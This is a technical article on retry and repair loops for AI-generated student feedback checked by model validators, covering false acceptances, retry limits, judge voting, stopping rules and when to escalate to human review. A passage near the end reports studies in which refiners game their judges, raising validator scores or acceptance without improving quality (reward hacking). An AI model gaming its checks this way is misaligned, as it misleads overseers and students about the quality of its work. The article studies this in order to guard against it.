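Retrying does almost all of its damage on the hard tasks. After one attempt, 66 of the 200 students would go to human review. Two more attempts cut that number to 7, but of the 59 students no longer sent to review, about 42 received an invalid comment and 17 a valid one.

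Comments that pass on a retry are invalid more often than those that pass on the first attempt (39% compared with 14%), because rejected tasks are more likely to be hard. Hard tasks make up 20% of all tasks, but 55% of those rejected once and 86% of those rejected twice.

Retries can therefore shrink the human review queue by letting bad feedback through. A developer who tracks only escalated cases would see the number fall from 120 to 7 and might well conclude that the loop was working.

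With the stricter validator (*f* = 0.1), retries do much less harm. When it rejects a valid draft, a retry usually gets feedback through. When some tasks are hard, 78 tasks still go to a person after three attempts, and nearly all of them are hard ones, which people should review.

If the generator can't do a task at all, *p* = 0, and a loop with no retry limit passes an invalid draft after 1 / *f* attempts on average. That is ten attempts for the strict validator and fewer than two for the lenient one.

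### From unit tests to judges

The early evidence comes from code. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write many solutions to short Python problems. They used each benchmark's original unit tests as the validator and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct.

Several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. The share of passing programs that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts. As in the example above, the models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and false acceptances were more likely on the hard problems that remained.

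Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when mistakes carry a penalty. A correct program earned one point, and the loop scored zero if no program passed. When a wrong program lost four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even though the calculation ignored the cost of computing. With a large enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts at all. Errors built up at quite different rates across models, and the team couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 70B got worse so much faster than the Code Llama models.

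The models are now old, but the limit doesn't depend on their age. Iyengar tested a more general version of the formula on public data from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions, programming and software repair. The data included answers from 26 models and results from 175 software agents. The validators included unit tests, eight language-model judges and 19 reward models, which score answers.

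In the study, Llama 3 8B generated up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems. It produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer gave the right result for only about 43%. This selection method wouldn't suit feedback, because comments are worded differently, but the gap shows how little extra generation helps when the selection step is weak.

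The same data show that an average *p* can be very misleading. Llama 3 8B was right on 27% of attempts overall, and ten attempts produced at least one correct answer to 61% of the problems. If every problem were equally hard, that figure would have been 96%. It was lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

A better generator doesn't fully solve the problem, because *f* can rise along with *p*, as it did for the mathematics solutions described earlier. On one of the Python benchmarks that Stroebl and colleagues used, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna 7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

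### Watching the queue empty

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that false acceptances can clear a queue. The study replayed stored answers to programming and mathematics problems, with a budget averaging 16 attempts per problem. A simulated validator accepted every correct answer and a chosen percentage of wrong ones. Once it accepted an answer, the problem left the pool and the remaining attempts went to the others.

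| False acceptance rate | Programming: correct / wrong / still in the pool | Mathematics: correct / wrong / still in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% / 0% / 94.4% | 45.5% / 0% / 54.5% |
| 1% | 5.8% / 16.6% / 77.6% | 44.6% / 14.6% / 40.8% |
| 5% | 5.1% / 78.5% / 16.4% | 38.2% / 61.8% / 0% |
| 10% | 4.4% / 95.6% / 0% | 30.2% / 69.8% / 0% |

Llama 3 8B attempted the programming problems and Gemma 2B the mathematics. With a perfect validator, 94% of the programming problems would still have no accepted answer at the end. If the validator wrongly accepted 10% of bad answers, every programming problem would have an accepted answer, but nearly all of those answers would be wrong. The number of correct answers also fell, because the validator accepted wrong answers to some problems before the model could find the right ones.

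False rejections did much less damage than false acceptances. When the validator rejected 20% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, the share of mathematics problems solved fell only from 45.5% to 41.4%. After rejecting a correct answer, the loop can still find another, but it stops once it accepts a wrong one.

These were small models working on problems that they mostly couldn't solve, and 16 attempts is far more than a feedback system would normally allow. Feedback generators succeed much more often. But validators of feedback can have false acceptance rates far above 10%. If the generator can't do a task, a validator with a false acceptance rate of 5% has a 56% chance of accepting a bad output within 16 attempts, and one with a rate of 60% has a 94% chance within three.

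### Retries on actual feedback

Few studies have measured how retrying affects feedback itself. In the programming-hint system of Phung and colleagues, precision held up when the limit rose from one attempt to three. That fits the formula if the tasks were about equally hard, but the number of hints withheld suggests they weren't. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the first-attempt failure rate would have left only about 7 students without a hint after three attempts, but 17 went without one.

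Some programs were probably harder than others, and the attempts may also have been too similar. GPT-4 wrote the hints at a temperature of 0, which favours the most likely wording, although each attempt also produced a new corrected program for the prompt. A retry that produces almost the same draft adds little chance of success. Iyengar lists near-duplicate candidates as a limitation of the formula, especially with many attempts.

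Precision most likely held up because the validator was fairly strict. According to the published figures, it let through roughly 30% of the bad hints on a single attempt, though there were only eight or nine of them. Most of the difficult cases seem to have ended with no hint, as they should, rather than a bad one.

Pipelines that produce training data can also leave a failed task and try a different one. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a fixed number of attempts on a pool of problems. One retries each problem until it is solved, and the other tries every problem once before returning to the failures. The paper proves that the second method solves more problems on average for any mix of difficulties, even with an imperfect validator, as long as the validator passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. A course can't skip a student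 and move on to another, but it can still treat repeated rejection as a sign that the task is hard for the generator.

### Trading attempts for strictness

Retries are most useful alongside a strict validator, because they make up for the valid drafts it rejects. Without retries, a strict validator can reduce the number of good results. Iyengar studied an AI agent that fixed software bugs and a language model that checked its fixes. With one attempt per bug, submitting every fix would have resolved 32.5% of the bugs. Submitting only the fixes that the checker rated above 0.5 resolved 25.1%, because the checker rejected some good fixes and the agent could not try again. With four or more attempts, a stricter threshold worked better.

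Raising the pass mark of a validator that gives scores usually increases both precision and the number of attempts. But Dorner and colleagues proved that how well a validator will work at a strict pass mark can't be predicted from its results at a lenient one. Two validators can perform equally well when they reject few answers, then differ as the pass mark rises.

This is because a validator with a low pass mark only has to recognise the worst answers, while one with a high pass mark has to separate correct answers from the most convincing wrong ones. If the top scores contain a fixed proportion of wrong answers, raising the pass mark further leads to more retries without improving precision. Developers should therefore measure precision at the pass mark they intend to use.

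### Asking again

A yes-or-no validator has no pass mark to raise, so one way to make it stricter is to check each draft twice and accept only those that pass both times. If the two checks made independent mistakes, the lenient validator's false acceptance rate would fall from 60% to 36%, and its true acceptance rate from 95% to about 90%. In the example with equally hard tasks, the ceiling would rise from 86% to 91%. If both checks made the same mistakes, the second would add cost without changing which drafts pass.

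A loop becomes more lenient when it rechecks a rejected draft and accepts it if it passes the second time. If the two checks made independent mistakes, the false acceptance rate would rise from 60% to 84%, and the ceiling would fall to about 83%.

Real judges share many of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Even when two judges differed only in the random seed used to train them, their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

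Using the strongest models from different companies didn't solve this. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were worth about 1.4 independent votes, by the formula Kohli used for a panel of nine.

Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent information but didn't always make the panel more accurate. On one dataset, adding five open models to six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all 11 was right on 91.5% of items, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, where those three were less accurate, the mixed panel did better than they did (71.3% against 68.0%).

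### When a majority vote lowers precision

Majority voting favors whichever verdict most judges would give, so a false claim that most of them would accept is more likely to pass than it would be with a single judge.

Iyengar gives an exact condition for when this lowers the precision ceiling. Let *T*₁ and *F*₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a single call to a judge accepts, and let *Tₖ* and *Fₖ* be the shares that a majority of *k* calls accepts. Voting lowers the ceiling when

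*Fₖ* / *F*₁ > *Tₖ* / *T*₁,

that is, when it multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones.

One of the study's invented examples shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of wrong answers are convincing enough to pass three calls in four, and the other 40% pass only one call in twenty. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%, because most calls pass each convincing answer. If 90% of correct answers always pass and the rest never do, both methods accept 90% of correct answers. With a generator that is right 40% of the time, voting therefore lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

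The ceiling can also rise when false acceptances increase. If each correct answer instead had a 60% chance of passing any one call, a large enough vote would accept all of them. The ceiling would then rise from 46% to 53%, even with the same increase in false acceptances.

To see which effect dominates in practice, Iyengar used eight language-model judges and answers written by Llama 3.1 70B. Each call went to a judge chosen at random, and the study compared one call with a majority of nine:

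| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics), one call | 50.7% | 93.1% |
| MATH-500, majority of nine | 53.4% | 95.5% |
| Effect of voting on MATH-500 | × 1.052 | × 1.026 |
| Effect of voting on GPQA (graduate-level science) | × 0.75 | × 1.07 |

On MATH-500, voting increased false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. It lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely moved, and the share of problems answered correctly changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. So the extra calls mostly wasted money and did only slight harm. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote nearly always accepts those answers too.

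On GPQA, using nine calls instead of one raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions and the average ceiling from 57% to 64%. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

Neither benchmark is about feedback, so the results may not carry over to comments on student work. Developers can run the same comparison on comments that people have already labelled, counting how many valid and invalid ones pass with a single call and with a majority vote. If voting increases the number of invalid comments that pass by a larger factor than the number of valid ones, it will lower the precision of the feedback students receive.

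## How many retries should be allowed?

One repair is usually worthwhile, a second often is, and more than three rarely are. These numbers come mainly from software, where tests show fairly reliably whether a repair worked. When a model does the checking, a repair can also spoil a valid draft, so the right limit depends on how often that happens.

### Repair with a reliable check

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran existing programming tools with up to ten repairs per task. The tools wrote code, wrote tests or translated programs into another language, and compilers and tests checked the results. Each tool ran with three inexpensive models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The table shows how much each repair raised the number of completed tasks compared with the previous step, averaged over the models.

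| Tool and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Largest gain in repairs 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, writing tests | 267% | 92% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
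| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.1% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Compounding these averages suggests that the first four repairs produced roughly 80% to 98% of the total gain, depending on the tool. The team ran most combinations only once, so the small differences in the later columns may be noise.

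The last two rows show the same tool and differ only in whether its first prompt included the tests. Without them, it completed very few tasks until it learned from a failed attempt what the tests required. When the tests were included from the start, the first repair added only 4.6%. A feedback generator that hasn't seen the checklist will waste its first attempt in the same way, so its prompt should include the checklist.

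In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at short Python problems. After each failure, the model received its own program and the error message. Four retries raised the share of problems solved by 5 to 17 percentage points on one problem set and by 16 to 30 points on the other. The first two retries produced 76% to 95% of that improvement.

Success depended on the information in the error message. On the first set, the models fixed about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, which the message identifies, but only about 45% of programs that ran but gave the wrong answer. The reasons a validator gives can make a similar difference. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) had a model correct rules it had written. It succeeded on the first request in 5 of 10 cases. When the error message named the fix, it succeeded in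 all 10.

*RefineBench* is closer to feedback because it includes essays and legal questions, and a model checks the answers against a checklist. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up to five versions of each answer. The figures show the share of answers that met every item:

| What the model knew when revising | First version | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.1% | 31.3% |
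| The whole checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| The items it had failed | 29.5% | 76.4% | 87.9% | 94.7% |

Models that weren't given the criteria made almost no improvement over four revisions. Knowing the criteria produced most of the gain on the first revision, and knowing which items had failed mattered more in later ones. When models received only half of the checklist items, they fixed those and mostly left the other faults in place. A validator that stops at the first fault will therefore use more retries than one that lists every fault at once.

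The 94.7% is the share of answers that the validator accepted. GPT-4.1 both identified the failed items and scored the revised answers, so people might have judged fewer of the answers valid.

### What carries over to a model validator

When only a model checks the feedback, each retry probably still helps less than the one before, and giving specific reasons for a rejection probably still helps. But retrying is riskier than it is with tests, because a model validator rejects some valid feedback, and the refiner then has to change something that was already right. Tests rarely reject a correct program, so a correct program usually leaves the loop before a repair can damage it.

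*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) tested repair without a reliable check. Models edited the code behind 100 drawings, following instructions such as removing a shark's teeth. A validator scored up to five versions of each edit and explained what was wrong. Eight people then rated the results at every step.

The benefit of repair depended on the generator. With Gemini 3 Flash as the validator, Qwen3-VL, the weaker generator, got 20 to 24 edits exactly right at first and 33 to 36 after repair. Gemini 3 Flash started at about 75, and repair with the same model as the validator added only a few. When the researchers replaced the validator with a fixed message saying that the edit hadn't been made, Qwen still improved somewhat, but Gemini got worse, since it had more correct edits that a false complaint could spoil.

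Gemini reached 85 correct edits with a different check, which scored each picture by comparing it with versions that people had already rated perfect. The check gave no written reasons. It worked because it stopped the loop at the right time. A feedback system has no such versions to compare against, but the result suggests that a strong generator benefits more from accurate verdicts than from extra rounds.

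Written advice can also get worse with repeated revision. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for rice farmers and revised it ten times, adding new analysis each time. Twelve crop scientists scored every version. The average score rose by about a third, peaked after three or four revisions, and then fell below the first version's. The advice became more specific at first, but also grew longer and began to include economic claims that the data didn't support.

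This was a single series of eleven documents, and the model had no checklist for deciding when to stop. The series shows that revision can go too far, but it's weak evidence that three is the right limit.

Results are mixed for models that revise their own answers without outside feedback. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that the benefit levelled off after the first revision, and recommends generating fresh answers or using an outside check after that. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that revision kept correcting wrong answers over several rounds while making relatively few right ones wrong. Later repairs can therefore help, but a developer has to measure their effect on the kind of feedback being generated.

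### When a repair does more harm than good

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe a repair with two probabilities. Let *α* be the chance that it fixes an invalid draft, and *β* the chance that it spoils a valid one. If the current draft is valid with probability *b*, then after one repair the probability is

*b*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *b*)*α*.

Subtracting *b* gives the expected gain:

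(1 − *b*)*α* − *bβ*.

The gain is positive only while *b* is below the break-even point,

*b*\* = *α* / (*α* + *β*).

If a repair fixes half of invalid drafts (*α* = 0.5) and spoils a tenth of valid ones (*β* = 0.1), the break-even point is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, the lenient validator rejected 120 first drafts, 40 of which were valid. The probability that a rejected draft was valid was therefore 0.33, well below 0.83, so it should be repaired. One repair raises the probability to 0.63.

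Now suppose the generator is better, with 95% of its drafts valid, but the validator is far too strict, passing only 70% of valid drafts and 20% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it rejects 325, of which 285 are valid. A rejected draft therefore has a 0.88 probability of being valid, and a repair would lower that to 0.85. More retries can't solve this, so the developer should correct the checklist or the validator, or have something else confirm each rejection before a repair begins.

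If every draft were repaired repeatedly, whatever the verdict, the share of valid drafts would settle at the break-even point, *b*\*. With these numbers, that would be 83%, whether the share started at 30% or at 95%.

*α* probably falls from one round to the next, because the refiner fixes the easy faults first. *β* depends on the reasons the refiner receives. A false complaint about one phrase may do little damage, but a false claim that the diagnosis is wrong could ruin the comment. As described earlier, a judge that can't see the source gives a lot of bad advice, which raises *β*.

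### A test of the break-even rule

Wu and colleagues built a stopping rule, VRR-Stop, on this model and tested it mainly on mathematics. A small model wrote an answer, and a validator, usually the same model, voted on it eight times. The rule starts with the share of first answers that are normally valid, then uses the votes and the validator's known error rates to estimate *b*. It triggers another repair only if *b* is below the break-even point.

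In the normal setting, repair worked well. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, *α* was 0.42 and *β* only 0.02, so the break-even point was 0.95. Five repairs raised the share of valid answers from 74.0% to 87.5%.

The team also created stress settings by changing a number or condition in the refiner's copy of the problem while the validator still saw the original. A feedback system could have the same fault if the refiner received an old version of an exercise. In the stress setting for Qwen2.5-3B, *β* rose to 0.79 and the break-even point fell to 0.29.

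| Setting | No repair | Five repairs, whatever the verdict | VRR-Stop | Fallback rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, normal | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered problem | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B, altered problem | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, altered problem | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The paper's headline result is the 60.6-point gap between VRR-Stop and five repairs in the second row, but few feedback systems would keep repairing a draft that had already passed. A fairer comparison is with a loop that stops once most votes are favourable. That loop reached 69.0%, and VRR-Stop beat it by 3.2 points. VRR-Stop beat making no repairs by 2.2 points, a difference too small to rule out chance.

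The difference is small because, for first answers, the sophisticated rule amounts to a majority vote. With the error rates measured in that setting, a first answer with four favourable votes out of eight has about a 27% chance of being valid, just below the break-even point of 29%, while one with five has about a 75% chance. The two rules would differ more if repair were safer or the validator more lenient.

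VRR-Stop failed with Llama 3 8B as the validator. The model accepted 39% of valid answers and 36% of invalid ones, so its votes barely helped distinguish the two. VRR-Stop misestimated the validator's error rates and kept repairing answers, and the share of valid answers fell from 80.3% to 22.3%.

The fallback rule, meant for cases like this, keeps the first answer unless a later one gets at least five more favourable votes out of eight. It held validity at 79.3% for Llama but lost about half the benefit of repair in the normal setting. To choose between the rules, a developer can check on labelled examples whether the validator passes clearly more valid drafts than invalid ones.

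Both rules treat the eight votes as independent. Since repeated checks by one model tend to share mistakes, the votes provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

### Higher scores without better feedback

Wu and colleagues warn that the validator's acceptance rate can rise while the share of valid drafts falls. They illustrate this with a sketched curve and a traced example in which a charge applied every 10 minutes. The first answer, $75, was correct but received only four of eight votes. The refiner's copy of the problem had been altered to say every 17 minutes, so the refiner changed the answer to $40, which received six votes. In the main stress test, a repair turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 55% of the problems. In 24% of these harmful repairs, the wrong answer received most of the votes.

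Under their own model, the overall acceptance rate can rise while validity falls only if the validator's error rates change during the retries. Those rates may well change, because each repair gives the refiner information about what the validator rejects. The refiner can then remove whatever triggers the rejection without fixing the fault.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a model repeatedly edited essays using feedback from a judge model. The judge scored the original essays about as people did, but scored the edited ones much higher than people did. The gap was larger when the judge and the writer shared a conversation history, and smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. Those models are old, but guarding against the problem takes little effort. The validator should see the current draft, the student's work and the checklist, but not earlier drafts or its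 own earlier feedback.

Repeated revision also tends to make text more uniform. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that scientific text changed quickly in the first few revisions and then settled near the model's preferred style. Feedback can likewise stop changing and still contain a false claim about the student's code.

The fourteen model judges in the rice study scored the advice 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the crop scientists did on every criterion, but they ranked the versions in a similar order, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.90. A model judge might therefore help find the round at which quality peaks, even if its scores are too high to compare with a fixed pass mark. Its rankings still need to be checked against human rankings.

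### Rules for stopping

A fixed limit is the simplest rule, and every loop needs one in case the other rules fail. But it treats all drafts alike, whether the last repair nearly succeeded or changed nothing.

A loop can also stop when the same failure recurs. In "Critique and Repair", a design by Handschuh and colleagues, the system classifies the failure, states it in the next request, and retries up to a limit. If the same error message appears twice in a row, the system stops early, and a person or a stronger model can take over. A call that fails for technical reasons counts separately, because the failure gives no information about the draft.

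Model validators rarely word a complaint the same way twice, so it's better to compare failed checklist items by their item numbers. The loop should remember all earlier failures, since a repair can bring one back. On one of Arimbur's problems, Llama 4 Maverick replaced a wrong answer with an undefined name, then returned to wrong answers, and finally wrote a program that never finished. With the comment on `count_passes`, a refiner might remove the solution and make the comment too vague, then fix the vagueness by putting the solution back.

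```
seen = []

for attempt in 1 .. max_attempts:
    failed, reasons = validate(feedback, task, student_work, checklist)
    if failed is empty:
        return feedback
    if failed in seen:
        break
    seen.append(failed)
    if attempt < max_attempts:
        feedback = refine(feedback, reasons)

escalate(feedback, reasons)
```

Here `failed` is the set of item numbers marked "no". The rule adds no overhead, but it sometimes stops the retries too early. For example, a comment with two false claims can fail the same item twice even though the first repair removed one of them.

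Another option is to stop when revisions barely change the text's meaning. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this on 60 questions that required combining facts from several passages. One model wrote an answer and revised it after criticism, for up to six rounds. Stopping after two consecutive small changes in meaning saved 38% of the tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), with no detectable loss of quality. But keeping the first draft saved 86% with no worse measured quality, so the revision loop wasn't worth running in this test.

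A version that also had a judge score every draft used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because the judging used more tokens than it saved. This matters less in a compliance check, which has to judge every draft anyway.

Keeping the best draft protects against a bad last repair. In Shrivastava's study, choosing the highest-scoring round for each question would have raised the average score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than any stopping rule did. Some of that gain is probably not real, because the same noisy judge both chose the best round and scored it. Keeping the best draft is less useful in a loop that releases only drafts that pass, though it can still determine which version a person sees first.

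### Weighing the gain against the cost

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, work out when another repair is worth paying for. Let *x* be the score of the best version so far, from 0 to 1, *c* the cost of a repair, and *V* the value of raising the score from 0 to 1. The loop should continue while

*V* × (expected improvement in *x*) > *c*.

If the best version is always kept and the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises, the best policy is provably to stop retrying once the score reaches a threshold that is the same in every round. For example, a repair by Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent, so if a perfect score is worth $1, another repair is worthwhile only if it is expected to raise the score by more than 0.01.

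The team estimated the expected improvement from 50 programming tasks and tested the policy on 50 others. The policy did better than every fixed limit from one to six repairs, across three models and four values of *V*. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost kept rising at a steady rate.

This study scored programs by running them and measuring their speed and memory use. When a model does the scoring instead, the highest-scoring version may just be the one the model overrates most. The formula also leaves out the harm from releasing wrong feedback, which usually matters much more than the few cents another call costs.

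A related rule is to revise only drafts that seem poor enough to need it. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) recommends this after asking experts to rate original and revised answers. The experts were less likely to want further changes to answers they rated higher, although the correlation was modest (−0.33). A compliance check already follows this rule, because only drafts that fail the check are revised.

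### Switching methods

When repair stops working, starting over may help. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) measured how quickly repeated debugging became less effective for each model, and used this to decide when to discard the program and begin again. All six models improved, with Llama 3.1 8B going from solving 72.6% of problems to 82.8%.

Arimbur compared repair with independent sampling for four models. With five attempts each, repair solved more problems for two models, independent sampling solved more for the smallest one, and the two methods tied for the fourth. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but some of that saving arose because the test drew all five samples for every problem, whereas a retry loop would have stopped at the first success.

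Whether to repair or regenerate a rejected draft also depends on why drafts fail. In the example of 1,000 comments, repair produces a valid draft 63% of the time. If all tasks are equally hard, regeneration does so 80% of the time. But with 800 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, more than half of the rejected tasks are hard, and regeneration succeeds only about 54% of the time. Regeneration is therefore better when failures are random, while repair is better when tasks are hard for the generator, provided the validator's reasons for rejection are correct.

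The other alternative is to use a stronger refiner. In Arimbur's first set of problems, Llama 3.1 8B eventually fixed 30% of its failures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 73% of its own. Using an expensive model only for drafts that have failed keeps the extra cost small.

### Setting the limit from a pilot

To set the limit, a developer can run the loop on real tasks and allow more attempts than it is likely to need. The developer saves every draft and verdict but doesn't release any feedback. Qualified people then label the drafts without seeing the verdicts.

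To choose the limit, they only need to label the rejected drafts and the repaired versions that follow them. First drafts that passed don't affect the choice, although a sample of them is useful for estimating the validator's error rates. Comparing labels before and after each repair gives *α* and *β*. It's best to measure *β* on valid drafts that the validator rejected, because those are the ones the live system will repair.

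An invented pilot, continuing the earlier example, runs 1,000 tasks with up to three attempts each. The first repair fixes half of the invalid drafts, but the second fixes only 4 of the remaining 18.

| Attempt | Drafts checked | Valid and passed | Invalid and passed | Rejected | Invalid share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 760 | 120 | 120 | 14% |
| 2 | 120 | 72 | 26 | 22 | 27% |
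| 3 | 22 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 50% |

The second repair still increases the number of valid drafts, from 4 of 22 to 8. However, half of the comments that pass on the third attempt are wrong. The break-even point shows only whether a repair improves a draft, so the developer also has to decide whether the results are good enough to release.

If rejected drafts go to a person, each comment that passes on a retry saves one review, and each invalid one does some harm. Ignoring the cost of the calls, a retry is worthwhile while

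invalid share of newly passed comments < cost of a review / cost of a wrong comment.

Suppose a review costs $3 and the developer values the harm of a wrong comment at $10. A retry is then worthwhile if the number of wrong comments it releases is less than 30% of the number of reviews it saves. The first retry saves 98 reviews, worth $294, and releases 26 wrong comments, which do $260 of harm. The second saves $48 in reviews but does $80 of harm. The system should therefore allow one retry, or two attempts in total. This assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they do, retries look somewhat better.

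If the system withholds failed feedback instead, the developer has to weigh the value of the extra valid comments against the harm from the invalid ones. In this pilot, the first retry would be justified only if a valid comment were worth more than about $3.60.

These estimates are uncertain because the samples are small. For the first retry, 26 invalid comments out of 98 is consistent with a true share of about 19% to 36%, so even this pilot doesn't establish that the retry meets the 30% limit. Estimates of *β* are even less certain. If a repair spoiled 4 of the 40 valid drafts, the true rate could be about 3% to 24%. With *α* at 0.5, the break-even point would then be between 0.68 and 0.94. Only a third of the rejected drafts here are valid, so the first repair improves them at either extreme.

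Wu and colleagues used up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts for their estimates. A smaller course won't have that many rejections, so it could start with one repair and collect labels as it goes. The developer should repeat the pilot after changing the generator, refiner, validator or checklist, because any of these can affect how often a repair helps or does damage.

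## When should a sample be sent to a person?

Sending a sample to a person when its retries run out is a weak safeguard on its own, because people see only what the validator rejected and never what it wrongly passed. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments with easy and hard tasks, people receive 7 tasks after three attempts, while 164 invalid comments go out to students.

A loop therefore needs other triggers, including some that apply to feedback that has passed:

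| Trigger | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retries exhausted | Tasks the generator can't do; valid feedback that keeps failing | Everything the validator passed |
| Validators disagree | Wrong passes that at least one validator rejects | Mistakes the validators share |
| Low confidence in a pass | Wrong passes that were close calls | Confident mistakes |
| High-stakes criterion | Any error where a mistake would be costly | Errors on the other criteria |
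| Unfamiliar input | Errors on work unlike the labelled cases | Errors on familiar work |

If every validator confidently passes a wrong comment on a familiar exercise, these triggers will send it to a person only if the criterion is high-stakes. Finding the other errors of this kind requires a random audit.

**Disagreement** between validators is an easy signal to set up, but validators share many of their mistakes, as Kohli's panel of nine judges did. Asking one validator repeatedly is even less informative. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models judge whether students' science answers met individual rubric items, which is close to what a checklist validator does. When a model judged the same item five times, the votes were unanimous in 89.5% of cases. More than a fifth of the majority verdicts were wrong, so at least half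 of the wrong verdicts must have been unanimous.

When models disagree, combining their answers may not help. Zhou, Wang and Li (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok and GPT grade 180 submissions from a software engineering course. The two models graded quite differently, and simple ways of combining their grades did not bring the results closer to the human scores. If two models disagree about a sample, sending it to a person is therefore better than averaging their grades.

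**Confidence** can come from the validator's own rating, from repeated votes, or from the probability the model gives to the word "yes" or "no". Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that simply asking for a rating from 1 to 10 produced the scores that best matched actual accuracy. But even the model with the best-calibrated ratings rated a randomly chosen correct verdict above a randomly chosen wrong one only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across ratings and word probabilities, 86% of scores were above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so sending people only the samples that score below 0.5 would send them almost none.

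**High-stakes criteria** are ones where a single mistake does serious harm, for example when a comment suggests that a student copied someone else's code. The simplest rule is to send every such comment to a person, whatever the validator's verdict.

**Unfamiliar input** includes a new exercise, a new programming language or a program much longer than any in the labelled set. Ordinary code can detect these. Gradual change is harder to spot, and *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a cheap judge can be unable to detect the change a developer is looking for. In its design, a stronger judge checks a small random sample, and the sampling rate increases as evidence of a change builds up.

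### The cost rule

Suppose a human review costs $3 and a wrong comment costs $40 in wasted study time, complaints and corrections. If a comment has probability *e* of being wrong, releasing it costs $40 × *e* on average. A person should review it when

*e* × cost of an error > cost of a review,

which here means when *e* is above 3 / 40, or 7.5%. This is the same rule that set the retry limit in the previous section, with a higher cost for errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost, provided the probabilities are accurate.

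A rule for sending samples to a person is most useful when some signal separates the passed comments that are likely to be wrong from the rest. In an invented example, a validator passes 1,000 comments, of which 60 are wrong. Of the 200 passed with the lowest confidence, 30 are wrong (15%), compared with 30 of the other 800 (under 4%).

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
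| Release everything | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Review everything | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Review the 200 least confident | $600 | $1,200 | $1,800 |

The 7.5% threshold is correct only if reviewers catch every error. If they miss one in five, a review prevents less harm and the threshold rises to about 9.4%.

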